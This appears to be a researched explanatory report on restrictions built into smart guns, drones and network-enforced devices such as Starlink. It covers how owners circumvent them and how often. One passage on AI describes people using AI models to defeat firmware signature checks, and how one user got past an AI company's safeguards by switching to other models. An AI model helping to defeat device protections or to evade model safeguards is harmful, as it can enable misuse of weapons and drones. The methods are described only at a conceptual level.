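Owners of Lodestar's LNK9 add and remove users through a phone app that connects by Bluetooth, according to The Firearm Blog's *Lodestar Launches LNK9 9mm Smart Pistol With Biometric Access*. The gun recognizes users without a remote server, and Lodestar emphasizes that nobody can disable it remotely. But an attacker might try to change the list of users through this wireless connection, which Biofire's pistol lacks.

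### Leaving a gun in the living room

The Board also worries that the technology will give owners "a false sense of security" and make them less likely to lock their guns away. Biofire markets its pistol as a gun that can sit out in a living room, and the Board doubts that leaving it out this way complies with Maryland's storage law.

Kloepfer replies that the gun is itself a form of safe storage. It is the first gun California has certified as a firearm safety device, and he wants other states to include personalized firearms in their storage laws. An owner who expects to need a gun in a hurry may never use a safe, and for that household a pistol that locks itself whenever someone puts it down is an improvement.

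The comparison is different for a household that already uses a safe, because moving the gun from the safe to a shelf gives a child more chances to pick it up. At the 0.3% false acceptance rate from the earlier example, a single attempt is very unlikely to succeed, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 26%. The true figure would be lower, because whatever made the sensors reject a child once will probably make them reject that child again. Even so, the lock may be adequate as a backup to the safe but not as a replacement for it.

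Biofire told The Truth About Guns that parents should teach children to treat every firearm as loaded and unlocked, "even a Smart Gun", and an owner who took that advice seriously would not leave the gun lying out.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

In the 1990s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories surveyed more than 300 American police officers about guns that recognize their users. Greene reports that concerns about reliability outnumbered those in any other category by almost three to one. Sandia's first requirement was therefore that the technology must not make a gun significantly less reliable than existing ones.

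The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) allows an average of no more than one malfunction per 2,000 rounds when testers fire 10,000 rounds from each of six pistols. The recognition system must work in either hand, with or without gloves, and must add no time to drawing and firing. A ring or wristband used for recognition counts as part of the pistol and must survive the same heat, cold, dust and water.

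The limit of 30 failures allows the recognition system a higher error rate than it first appears to. Most rounds are fired in long sessions, during which the gun may need to recognize the shooter just occasionally. Only 1,000 rounds per pistol follow a fresh draw from a holster, for a total of 6,000 draws. A gun that was otherwise perfect could fail to recognize its user on one draw in 200 and stay within the limit.

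The fingerprint sensor in the earlier example, with its 2% false rejection rate, would alone fail on about 120 of the 6,000 draws. Requiring both sensors would produce almost 300 failures. Letting either one unlock the gun would produce three or four, if their errors were independent. The reliability limit for a police pistol therefore practically forces designers to let either sensor suffice and to accept a higher risk of the gun unlocking for a stranger.

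The specification also requires the pistol to default to a state in which it can fire if the recognition system malfunctions. If someone tries to jam the system, the gun must detect this and let the operator shoot. Both rules make sense for an officer facing an armed suspect, but they also mean anyone who can cause a malfunction or imitate jamming may be able to unlock the gun.

A parent, unlike a police officer, would probably want a gun that stays locked when its electronics fail, as the iGun shotgun did. This protects a child who finds the gun with a dead battery, but it also prevents the owner from firing at a burglar. No single default suits both the officer and the parent, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell to both might need to build two versions. Drone designers face a similar choice about what a drone should do without a satellite signal, though the consequences of a mistake are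 usually less immediate.

### The missing tests

Nobody outside the companies has published measurements of how any of the current guns performs. Greene found in 2013 that no public data had demonstrated the overall reliability of a personalized firearm, and his review included no physical testing. Thirteen years later, the Maryland board knew of no public study or evaluation since his. The board relied on published material and commissioned no independent analysis.

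The available evidence on reliability is limited to scattered manufacturers' figures and anecdotes. Kodiak Industries predicted that its fingerprint-operated pistol would fail once in 10,000 uses, but as far as the Board knows, the company never sold one. A Biofire prototype twice failed to fire during a demonstration for Reuters in April 2023. In July 2023, Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders* reported that Biofire had not yet released failure rates, and that Kloepfer had promised to give them to customers before asking for final payment. The two failures in the demonstration can't be converted to a rate without the number of attempts, and they came before further testing that Biofire did ahead of full production in 2025.

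The lack of data also matters commercially. In a Johns Hopkins survey cited by Biometric Update, 70% of gun owners were concerned about whether the technology would work when they needed it. Kloepfer, who opposes laws requiring personalized guns, has suggested that states have their own police firearms experts evaluate the guns independently.

A useful evaluation would require many attempts. If testers recorded no false rejections in 5,000 independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.06%. They would need separate trials for wet hands, gloves and darkness, each with many users, because they could learn little about other people from 5,000 attempts by one person with clear fingerprints. To measure false acceptance, they would need to test people who resemble those the gun is meant to keep out, including the owner's children.

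## How owners remove restrictions from devices they hold

Tamper protection has to withstand an owner who can open the case and buy a second device to experiment on. Manufacturers usually combine several measures because any single one leaves an obvious gap.

### Signatures, start-up checks and old versions

A device that accepts only signed firmware checks the maker's signature before it installs an update. This check happens only during installation, so an owner can avoid it by changing the stored firmware without using the installer.

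Many devices verify their firmware each time they switch on, a process called secure boot. The first program to run is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. It verifies the signature on a second program, the loader, which verifies the main firmware. If a signature doesn't match, the sequence stops, so a drone won't start if its owner has altered the main firmware.

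The sequence works only if every program in it is free of serious mistakes, which a signature can't guarantee. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes such a mistake in the start-up firmware of servers, in widely shared open-source code dating from 2008. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to run their own code during start-up and alter the signature checks. The machine then loaded an unsigned operating system with secure boot still switched on. A real attacker would have to reach the server over a network at the right moment, so this flaw is no threat to a drone. However, any device that starts up this way can have a similar weakness.

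Signing the firmware doesn't protect settings that have to change after the device leaves the factory, such as the maximum height a pilot has chosen, because the maker can't include them in the signed file. If the firmware reads its height limit from unprotected memory, an owner who changes the stored number can fly higher without altering any signed code. To prevent this, the maker can let only an authorized program change the settings, or write an upper limit into the signed firmware. A limit in the signed firmware is harder to change, but it also makes exceptions harder to grant.

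Old firmware is a problem because its signature remains valid. If the maker fixes a version 5 flaw in version 6, an owner who wants the flaw back can reinstall version 5, and it will pass the signature check. To prevent this, the device stores a minimum version number that can only go up. Once version 6 has raised the minimum, the device rejects anything older. This also stops honest owners from going back if version 6 turns out to drain the battery.

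Cheap devices may have few of these protections. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho, 2026) examined three entry-level Holy Stone drones and obtained complete, repeatable copies of the firmware from two of them. The analysis found outdated software components with known vulnerabilities and none of the standard measures that make programming mistakes harder to exploit. A copy of the firmware lets an owner study how a restriction works, but the study did not attempt the separate problem of installing an altered version.

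### One success, many copies

An owner can work on a device without interruption and try again after a failed attempt, whereas thieves breaking into a bank vault have only until the guards arrive. The maker has to commit to a design before selling the device and then defend thousands of identical copies of it.

Numbers favour the owners too. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of finding a way around the protection, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

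$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 1,000 skilled hobbyists each have an independent 0.5% chance of removing a restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent. All 1,000 might fail against a design with no serious mistakes, while hobbyists who share partial results will do better than this calculation predicts.

The first success also makes things easier for everyone else. If finding a removal costs *F*, applying it to one device costs *a*, and *n* owners use it, the average cost per owner is

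$$\frac{F}{n}+a$$

If discovering how to remove a restriction takes 1,000 hours of expert work and 5,000 owners use the method, that work comes to 12 minutes per owner. Once the method is known, what matters is the effort each owner needs to apply it, which can be close to zero for a file that anyone can download. The hacker who defeated the Armatix pistol's lock with $15 of materials presumably also put in working time worth far more than $15, but the next person would not have to repeat that work.

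Makers can give each device its own key, so that a secret extracted from one is useless on the others. Separate keys don't protect against a mistake in the firmware that all the devices share.

### Four things an owner can change

Owners can defeat a drone's restriction by interfering with its computed position, its settings, its firmware or its hardware.

A false satellite position can place a drone outside a geofence's restricted zone without any change to the device. Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the firmware is genuine and works as designed. The maker can compare the satellite position with other sensors, but that risks grounding honest pilots when the sensors disagree. The drone also navigates by the false position, so the pilot may lose the automatic return home.

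Changing a setting is usually the easiest way to remove a restriction, and the easiest to undo. It works when the maker has left the restriction adjustable, perhaps for testing or for customers with special permission, and has not protected the setting well enough. The next update can restore the original value or lock the setting.

Altered firmware can remove every restriction at once and turn off any identification signal the drone broadcasts. It takes more skill to produce, because someone has to understand the original program and overcome the signature checks. It can also block later updates that the maker would use to restore the original firmware.

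Hardware changes replace or add a component. Each device takes money and labour to change, so sharing a method saves less than it does with software. An update may not be able to undo the change. Removing or modifying a part can be enough to defeat a mechanical block on a gun, but according to Kloepfer, it is not enough on Biofire's electronic gun.

### The trade in modified drones

The trade site DroneLife (2017) reported in July that pilots were removing DJI's flight restrictions in large numbers. Hobbyists had set up social media groups to share their findings, and a Russian company charged $200 for a software patch for one popular model. Pilots were reportedly holding contests for the photo taken from the greatest height.

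The company also sold hardware modifications, according to Neowin's *DJI updates its drones to defend against Russian software*. Its software was no easier to protect than DJI's, and other hackers worked out how it functioned and released it for free. Instructions spread across YouTube, Facebook and hobbyist forums, so pilots could remove restrictions without understanding firmware or paying someone who did.

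DJI responded with new firmware that fixed the reported weaknesses. Drones with vulnerable versions would update themselves when they connected to the internet, and DJI removed those versions from its servers. In a statement quoted by DroneLife, the company also warned that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications and promised further fixes "without further announcement". DroneLife doubted that this would end the hacking.

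The update made it harder to keep a drone modified, because its owner now had to keep it offline or wait for someone to defeat the new version. But DJI could not delete copies of the old firmware that hobbyists had already saved, or update drones that stayed offline. Six years later, a much larger operation than the hobbyists' was modifying DJI drones for soldiers.

### Altered firmware for the Russian army

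Both Russia and Ukraine use DJI drones in combat, although DJI opposes military use and stopped selling to both countries. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front introduced altered firmware for a DJI quadcopter and later extended it to other models. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removes the no-fly blocks and the limits on height and distance. It also switches off the identification signal that detection equipment looks for. Service centres can't restore the original firmware afterwards.

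The modified firmware also lets the drone fly without satellite positioning, which protects it from false signals. A geofence is a weakness on a battlefield because an enemy could make an unmodified drone land by sending it false coordinates that place it inside a no-fly zone.

By August 2024, more than 400 service centres across Russia and near the front were installing the firmware. The group claimed 100,000 modified drones that month, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military, has questioned the group's claims and considers them unverifiable. Shakirov replies that the growth works out at 500 to 560 drones a day, a manageable one or two for each centre. The totals are therefore feasible but unconfirmed, because they all come from the group itself. They may also count some drones more than once if centres install newer versions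 on them.

The group that removed DJI's restrictions does not let soldiers download its firmware. Service centres install it from laptops that the group supplies and updates from its servers. Shakirov thinks this is meant to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, though there have been occasional reports of leaks.

This arrangement gave attackers a single target. In July 2025, intruders broke into the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group told the centres to disconnect their laptops. It said the intruders had not altered the firmware and that the risk of hidden malicious code was "extremely low". Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov guesses Ukrainian military intelligence was behind the attack, since the agency had claimed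 a similar one on another Russian firmware project in February 2024.

If the group's figures are right, each day of disruption delayed more than 500 conversions. The Record later described the systems as "briefly" disabled, and centres could have caught up afterwards or used other firmware. The attack still slowed the modification of DJI drones in a way that DJI's own updates could not, because it disrupted the service that removed the restrictions, while DJI could reach only the drones.

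### The careless and the determined

A defender of usage restrictions could argue that they are worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because they were meant for careless users rather than armies. Most people who fly a drone somewhere dangerous have misread a map or not thought about the risk, and a block can stop them.

A block on flying near airports is still useful when carelessness causes most of the harm, even if owners can remove it. In a hypothetical year, 100 careless flights and 10 deliberate ones would endanger aircraft near an airport without the block. If it stops 95% of the careless flights and none of the deliberate ones, it prevents 95 of 110 dangerous flights, or 86%. But if a deliberate flight does 20 times as much harm on average, the block prevents only 32% of the harm. The block would therefore suit a regulator worried about accidents, but preventing terrorism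 would require another measure.

The same argument applies to personalized firearms. A four-year-old who finds a pistol will not take it apart, so a lock that a hobbyist can defeat may protect the child almost as well as an unbreakable one. But a thief can take the gun home and work on it there, so the lock may only delay its use.

The argument is weaker for drones because a careless pilot may also have removed the restrictions. A pilot who patches a drone to take photographs from higher up, or to escape a false block over a client's roof, may also lose the airport protection. If that pilot later misreads a map near an airport, the drone will take off. If 30 of the 100 careless flights in the example used modified drones, the block would stop about 67 of the 100 instead of 95. DJI therefore had a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep false blocks rare.

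The effort needed to remove a restriction also matters. The defence relies on only experts being able to do this, which the free patches of 2017 had already made doubtful for some models. AI may do the same for devices that too few experts care about.

### What AI does to the cost of discovery

Makers normally ship a program as machine code, which a processor can run but people find very hard to read. Reverse engineering means studying the finished product to work out how it functions. In its most demanding form, matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code that compiles to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte.

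Reverse engineering a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, the administrator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev recalled in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), published by 404 Media on 15 October. With recent AI models, anyone with a subscription could produce a basic working version, and the administrator announced that AI had "broken" the community side of the work. The site disabled its public index and stopped taking new projects but continued to track existing ones, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026).

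According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, decompilation suits AI agents well because they can check their own work. An agent writes source code, compiles it and compares the resulting machine code with the original. The comparison gives a clear pass or fail, so the agent can keep revising for hours without a person grading its work. TechSpot also credits better software tools and the volunteers, who had spent five or six years on many of the games that AI has now helped to finish.

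One developer used 17 AI agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of part-time work with help from other enthusiasts. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) reports that 83% of the rebuilt game's functions matched the original exactly.

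These reports concern games, and no secure boot stops an owner from running an altered game on an ordinary computer. Device firmware is harder to work on. The agent needs a readable copy, which a well-protected chip may prevent anyone from obtaining. Testing a change can mean loading it onto real hardware, where a mistake may leave the device unable to start. Understanding the code also doesn't reveal the maker's secret signing key. But removing a restriction only requires finding and changing the part of the program that enforces it, not rebuilding the whole program.

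The direct evidence on firmware consists of individual cases from the summer of 2026. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* describes how Chaz Schlarp modified the firmware of a webcam, a microphone and other accessories within hours. An AI model did most of the work, but Schlarp is a senior security engineer, so his results don't show what a beginner could do. In TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops*, an owner with physical access to one laptop used AI to defeat a firmware signature check and open locked settings. The owner did this by altering the program that checked the signature, rather than by breaking the cryptography, which was sound.

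Pardee's *Amazon kept shutting down my tablet* gives the best record of costs. Pardee bought the tablet for $114 and, after five months of diagnosis on an existing subscription, spent another $266 on AI models to take full control of it. No published method existed, and other enthusiasts thought it impossible. Pardee has twenty years' experience in technology and a background in security, but wrote that the most sophisticated step was prompting a model. Spending $266 to unlock one cheap tablet is poor value, but the sum is tiny as the discovery cost *F* for every owner of that model.

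These cases show that AI can help an owner get past real tamper protection, including a signature check, on some consumer hardware. None of the devices was a drone or a gun, and the cases can't provide a success rate because people rarely write about failed attempts.

AI companies have begun to limit this use of their models. Puri (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that the two companies' coding tools restricted some reverse engineering in the autumn of 2026, including work by people trying to remove advertising from their own smart televisions. OpenAI called its blocks accidental. A model has trouble telling a television owner from someone preparing a drone for an attack, because much of the technical work is the same. Users can also switch models. Anthropic's safeguards eventually stopped Pardee, who finished the job with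 models from other companies. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, expects people to move this work to models they download and run themselves.

Makers can use AI to find flaws before their customers do. Google's and Anthropic's models independently found the 18-year-old server flaw, and Anthropic's also wrote a fix. In December 2026, hardware companies were still delivering the corrected firmware, one server model at a time. Server operators want the update because it protects them from intruders, but a pilot who relies on a flaw to fly past a geofence has good reason to decline an update that fixes it.

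## Restrictions enforced over a network

An owner can decline a firmware update, which leaves the maker unable to repair a restriction that someone has broken. A maker can avoid this problem by moving part of the restriction onto a computer it controls. A device with a network-enforced restriction needs a remote service to work, and that service can deny it access.

### Where the refusal happens

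The device sends the service an identifier, ideally with a signature proving the identifier is genuine. The service looks up the identifier in a list and may also check the owner's account, the device's location or its speed. Some devices request permission only once, at activation, as China now requires of new drones. Others request it again every few weeks or stay in constant contact.

The strength of the restriction depends on what the device needs from the service. A satellite internet terminal needs the connection itself, so its owner could rewrite all of its firmware and still have no internet if the satellite operator refused service. A phone or a robot can run on its own hardware and needs only permission from the service. Firmware on the device enforces the block, so an owner who can alter that firmware may be able to make the device work without permission.

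A device that has to work offline must be able to run on an old permission for a while. If each permission lasts 30 days and the operator revokes it at a random moment, the device keeps working for 15 days on average. With one-day permissions, the average falls to 12 hours, but a surveyor's drone would stop on the second day of a trip beyond phone coverage, and every device would stop if the operator's servers failed for a whole day.

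Rules on a server can also change quickly. A service can apply a new rule, such as a boundary around a wildfire, to every device at its next check, whereas a drone with an outdated map lacks that boundary. The service's operator therefore has much more power than a firmware maker has. DJI's 2017 update could not reach drones that stayed offline, but a service can cut off one customer or region overnight, and the customer cannot go back to an old version.

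### A lock that owners want

Apple introduced Activation Lock for iPhones in September 2013. When an owner turns on Find My iPhone, Apple's server links the phone's identifier to the owner's account. A thief can erase the phone, but it will not work again until it contacts the server and someone enters the owner's password.

Thefts fell in the year after the launch. In February 2015 officials in New York, San Francisco and London, who had campaigned together for such locks, reported that iPhone thefts had dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved.

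Street crime can fall for many reasons, so comparing brands gives better evidence of the lock's effect. Police figures reported by the New York Times in June 2014 cover the lock's first six months. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones, most of which had no equivalent lock, rose by 12%. A general fall in crime would have reduced both. The lock therefore probably deterred some thieves, though others seem to have switched to Samsung phones. If Samsung was also gaining customers at the time, that would explain part of the difference.

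Phone theft continued despite the lock. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, when nearly every new phone had such a lock. Thieves can sell a locked phone for parts or trick the owner into unlocking it. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year.

Few owners have reason to bypass Activation Lock, because it restricts thieves. The people it wrongly locks out are mostly second-hand buyers and refurbishers, who can end up with a useless phone if the previous owner forgot to sign out.

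### Starlink's speed limit and approved list

SpaceX had to stop the Russian army from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX does not operate in Russia, but Russian soldiers in Ukraine were using smuggled terminals by 2023 (Meduza, *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*, 2026). Suppliers activated them through accounts registered outside Russia (Lapaiev, *Ukraine Responds to Russia’s Starlink Use*, 2026). The terminals carried live drone video to commanders, who used it to direct assault groups.

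SpaceX could have shut off Starlink along the whole front line, but the Ukrainian army had far more unverified terminals there than the Russians did. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said a cutoff would be "catastrophic" for the country's drone operations.

The balance changed when Russia began mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones. Operators could steer the drones by live video from far away, and jamming had little effect. By the autumn of 2025, a Russian unit was using cheap drones with Starlink antennas to hunt targets 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines. On 26 January 2026, a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026).

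Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced three days later that he had contacted SpaceX. The company quickly imposed a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine. Lapaiev and Osborne (*SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use*) both put the limit at 75 km/h, and Osborne calls it temporary. Meduza describes a limit of 90 km/h, with terminals rebooting after two minutes above it. Ukraine had used the same idea earlier, when Russia fitted drones with Ukrainian SIM cards and Ukraine disabled cards that were moving too fast.

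SpaceX used speed as a proxy for whether a terminal was guiding a weapon. A Russian drone could still fly below the limit, but defenders would have more time to shoot it down. At 75 km/h, it needs 64 minutes to reach a target 80 km away, twice as long as at 150 km/h. The limit also restricted fast Ukrainian drones, because speed doesn't show which side is flying a drone.

The approved list restricts Starlink terminals by identity. Ukraine's cabinet adopted a resolution under which only verified terminals would work in the country, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX allows or blocks each terminal on its network. Khimich dates the rules to 2 February. Two days later, Russian military bloggers reported that front-line troops had lost access.

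Both sides described a serious disruption in statements collected by TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said that Russian command had gone down and assaults had stopped in many areas. Ukrainian officials had reason to exaggerate, but the Moscow politician Andrey Medvedev also complained of "a hellish mess", and a pro-war Russian channel said there was no equivalent replacement. Nobody measured the effect, and TWZ could not verify a partisan group's claim that the confusion had led Russian troops to kill 12 of their own. Russia could still use fibre-optic cable and radio relays, which Meduza describes as far less convenient.

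The list also cut off Ukrainian soldiers who had not yet registered. Those who had registered might still have to wait, because the list changed only once a day. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the army's terminals with their own money, and some feared that the government would use the register to seize the terminals.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told users that they could not check whether a terminal was on the list, so a soldier whose terminal stayed offline could not tell whether the cause was a delay or a rejection. When asked how users could appeal against a block, the ministry replied that this was a security matter and promised details later.

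### Getting onto the list

Altering a terminal's firmware would not put it on the list, so Russia's agents targeted the registration process. Ukraine had foreseen this and required anyone with several terminals to register them in person at a government service centre. It later also let civilians register at post offices, with a typical wait of 48 hours, according to Censor.NET's *Starlink verification is now available at Nova Poshta and Ukrposhta branches*.

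In July 2026 Ukraine's security service arrested a man in Dnipro whom it accuses of registering more than 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia. Alieksieiev (2026), in *SBU Exposes Large-Scale Scheme to Activate Starlink for Russians*, reports that he registered them at post offices using the details of stand-ins. Post office registration was convenient for civilians, which also made the alleged scheme easier to carry out.

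Investigators later found smaller schemes, and may have missed others. In August, Racurs' *Russian Agent Registered 27 Starlinks for the Occupiers* reported that one of the 27 terminals had turned up with Russian troops in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region. In October, Racurs' *Russian Agent Tried to Activate 148 Starlink Systems for Russia* described an arrest in Kyiv.

Khimich argues that a service sold freely to civilians can never reliably keep out military users. The arrests support this, but the list still made access harder for Russia, which had been able to buy terminals abroad in bulk and now also needed people inside Ukraine who would risk prison. The Dnipro suspect faces up to 12 years. Each new terminal needs another registration, whereas a firmware patch for a drone can be copied almost for free once someone has written it.

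The security service also blocked every terminal it traced to the Dnipro scheme. An operator that discovers a circumvention of this kind can reverse it remotely.

### Machines that makers can disable

Remote locks can also make stolen machinery less useful. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN attributed the account to an unnamed contact, who also said that the thieves were looking for help to bypass the lock and could still make money by selling the machines for parts.

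The American company Boston Dynamics makes a four-legged robot called Spot. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and invited the public to drive it around a mock gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project and pointed out that its terms of sale forbade using robots to harm or intimidate people. It said a violation would void the warranty and end updates, servicing and repairs.

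The suggestion of a remote shutdown came from MSCHF, which warned its audience that every Spot had a "backdoor override". Neither the terms nor any override prevented the event, which went ahead on 24 February. Losing repairs is a weak deterrent for someone who needs the robot for an afternoon, though it matters to a company that depends on its robot for years.

American lawmakers have proposed location checks for exported AI chips, which smugglers have taken to China despite export controls. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Under the Chip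 Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to require location verification, and exporters would have to report chips that ended up in the wrong place. Buyers may suspect that a location check comes with an off switch, though it does not have to. Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors, which the company denied.

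### Who holds the switch

A service that can disable thousands of devices is worth attacking. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, intruders used the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems accepted the intruders' commands because they came through the operator's own system. The 2025 attack on the servers behind Russia's altered drone firmware exploited a similar dependence on a central service.

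Satellites and factories are also physical targets. After Russia lost access to Starlink, the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov suggested striking both, TWZ reports. According to intelligence findings described by Fortune (2026), Russia views Starlink as a grave threat. Russia already had a reason to attack Starlink because Ukraine's army depends on it, and the approved list gave Russia another.

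The other danger is that whoever controls the service will use it against its customers. American senators raised this concern in 2023, after learning that Musk had refused to provide coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet in Crimea. "Neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security, Senator Jack Reed said (Fortune, 2023).

SpaceX licenses Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to the US government, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield*. The government's involvement did not clarify who was in charge. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian officials and soldiers began reporting restrictions on Starshield. CBS News says these restrictions caused drones to stop in midflight and fall.

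Sources told Banco and Slattery that the order to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026), while sources told CBS News that Musk had made the decision (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). Musk said that US authorities owned and controlled Starshield (Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026). President Trump denied giving the order and said he did not know who had, and the Pentagon declined to investigate (Meduza, *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front*, 2026).

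Zoria (2026) recounts in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the restrictions lasted ten days and returned in November. President Zelensky said that terminals could not be used above 161 km/h, which kept Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that a Ukrainian military source told Axios that by the third day the limits were causing 100% of missions to fail. The source presumably meant missions that relied on fast drones with Starshield.

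On 27 November a senior member of Ukraine's military said that the Starshield speed limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Another source said that some missions had suffered very heavy losses and others had been cancelled, according to *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). The affected drones include one with a range of up to 700 km.

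Musk has accused Ukraine of using Starlink for offensive strikes and has indicated that the restrictions arose from concern that Russia would shoot down SpaceX's satellites. If that was the reason, Russia benefited from the satellites' vulnerability without attacking them.

Enforcing the restrictions in each terminal's firmware would have given SpaceX and Washington less power over Ukraine's army, but it would also have made smuggled Russian terminals harder to cut off. Dividing control between the two countries helps only partly. Ukraine decides which terminals to approve and SpaceX carries out the decision, so either can cut a terminal off. SpaceX imposed a speed limit within days of Ukraine's request in January, but a different speed limit that Ukraine asked it to remove in November was still in force at the end of that month.

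## How often restrictions are circumvented

Ukraine's security service knows how many Starlink terminals it has traced to the Dnipro scheme, but not how many it has yet to find. Makers of devices that work offline usually know even less, because an owner who removes a restriction has no reason to report it. Researchers' estimates of circumvention rates for several kinds of device range from below 1% to nearly half, partly because the devices differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

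### Why one rate is not enough

The Russian group that alters DJI firmware claimed that 250,000 drones had been modified. Calculating a circumvention rate from that count would require knowing how many DJI drones Russian forces had obtained and how many were still flying.

Counts of circumventions are usually incomplete. Altered firmware can switch off a drone's identification signal, so sensors that rely on this signal will miss some of the altered drones. Surveys also undercount circumventions if owners hide them for fear of a fine.

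Even an accurate circumvention rate for all owners can mislead about the few who intend harm. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people own a drone with a no-fly block and 500 of them have removed it, a rate of 5%. If 50 of the owners intend harm and 40 of those have removed the block, the rate among them is 80%. A regulator who knew only the 5% figure would think the block was largely effective, although it would do little to protect an airport from sabotage.

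### From circumvention to prevented harm

Circumvention is also just one of the ways a restriction can fail. A simple formula combines it with the others:

$$\text{prevented share}=c\times d\times(1-b)\times(1-s)$$

Here *c* is the share of harmful uses that would involve a device with the restriction, and *d* is the share of those that the check recognizes. Users circumvent the restriction in a share *b* of the recognized cases. The device blocks the rest, but a share *s* of the blocked uses goes ahead on another device.

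In an example with invented inputs, 70 of 100 dangerous flights would use a covered drone (*c* = 0.7), and the check recognizes 56 of them (*d* = 0.8). Pilots circumvent the block on 10% of those (*b* = 0.1), which leaves about 50 blocked flights. Pilots make 30% of these with another drone instead (*s* = 0.3), so the restriction prevents about 35 of the original 100. If the pilots are determined offenders who circumvent the block 80% of the time, it prevents only about 8. They would probably also be more willing to switch drones, which would reduce the number further.

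The formula also helps a maker decide what to improve. With the first set of inputs, perfect tamper protection would raise the prevented share from 35% to 39%, while a check that recognized every forbidden flight would raise it to 44%. Improving the map would therefore do more against careless pilots than improving the tamper protection.

Only *c* has a reasonable estimate for drones flown in the US. DJI made more than 96% of the drones in the operations that researchers detected for the US government, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Using 0.96 for *c* in the first example gives a prevented share of 48%. However, the researchers relied on identification signals, so their data would not include home-built drones that broadcast nothing, and someone planning an attack might well choose one.

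The prevented share doesn't count the lawful flights that the block stops by mistake. If pilots make a million lawful flights and the block wrongly stops 1% of them, it stops 10,000. The million and the 1% are again invented. In the first example, the block would stop about 280 lawful flights for every dangerous one it prevents. With determined offenders, it would stop almost 1,300, because it would prevent fewer dangerous flights while still stopping 10,000 lawful ones.

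### What sensors near airports have recorded

The most direct evidence on how pilots respond to DJI's zones comes from Tampa, Florida. For *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (2019), Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues put a DJI receiver on a rooftop for 19 days in early 2018. It picked up the radio link between each DJI drone and its controller and logged the drone's position. After discarding incomplete records, the researchers had 258 detections of 77 drones.

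None of the detections was in a Restricted Zone. Two were in authorization zones, which pilots could unlock themselves, so those may not have involved circumvention. Another 129 were in "enhanced warning" zones, where the pilot could override the restriction in the app, and 227 were in ordinary warning zones. Some zones overlapped. The researchers concluded that geofencing deters pilots only if it restricts the flight in some way.

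The pattern supports them, but the zones also differed in size and population. Nobody knows how many pilots would have flown in the Restricted Zones without the block. The sample of 77 drones is also small. If 3.8% of the area's drones entered a Restricted Zone during a typical period of this length, a random sample of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

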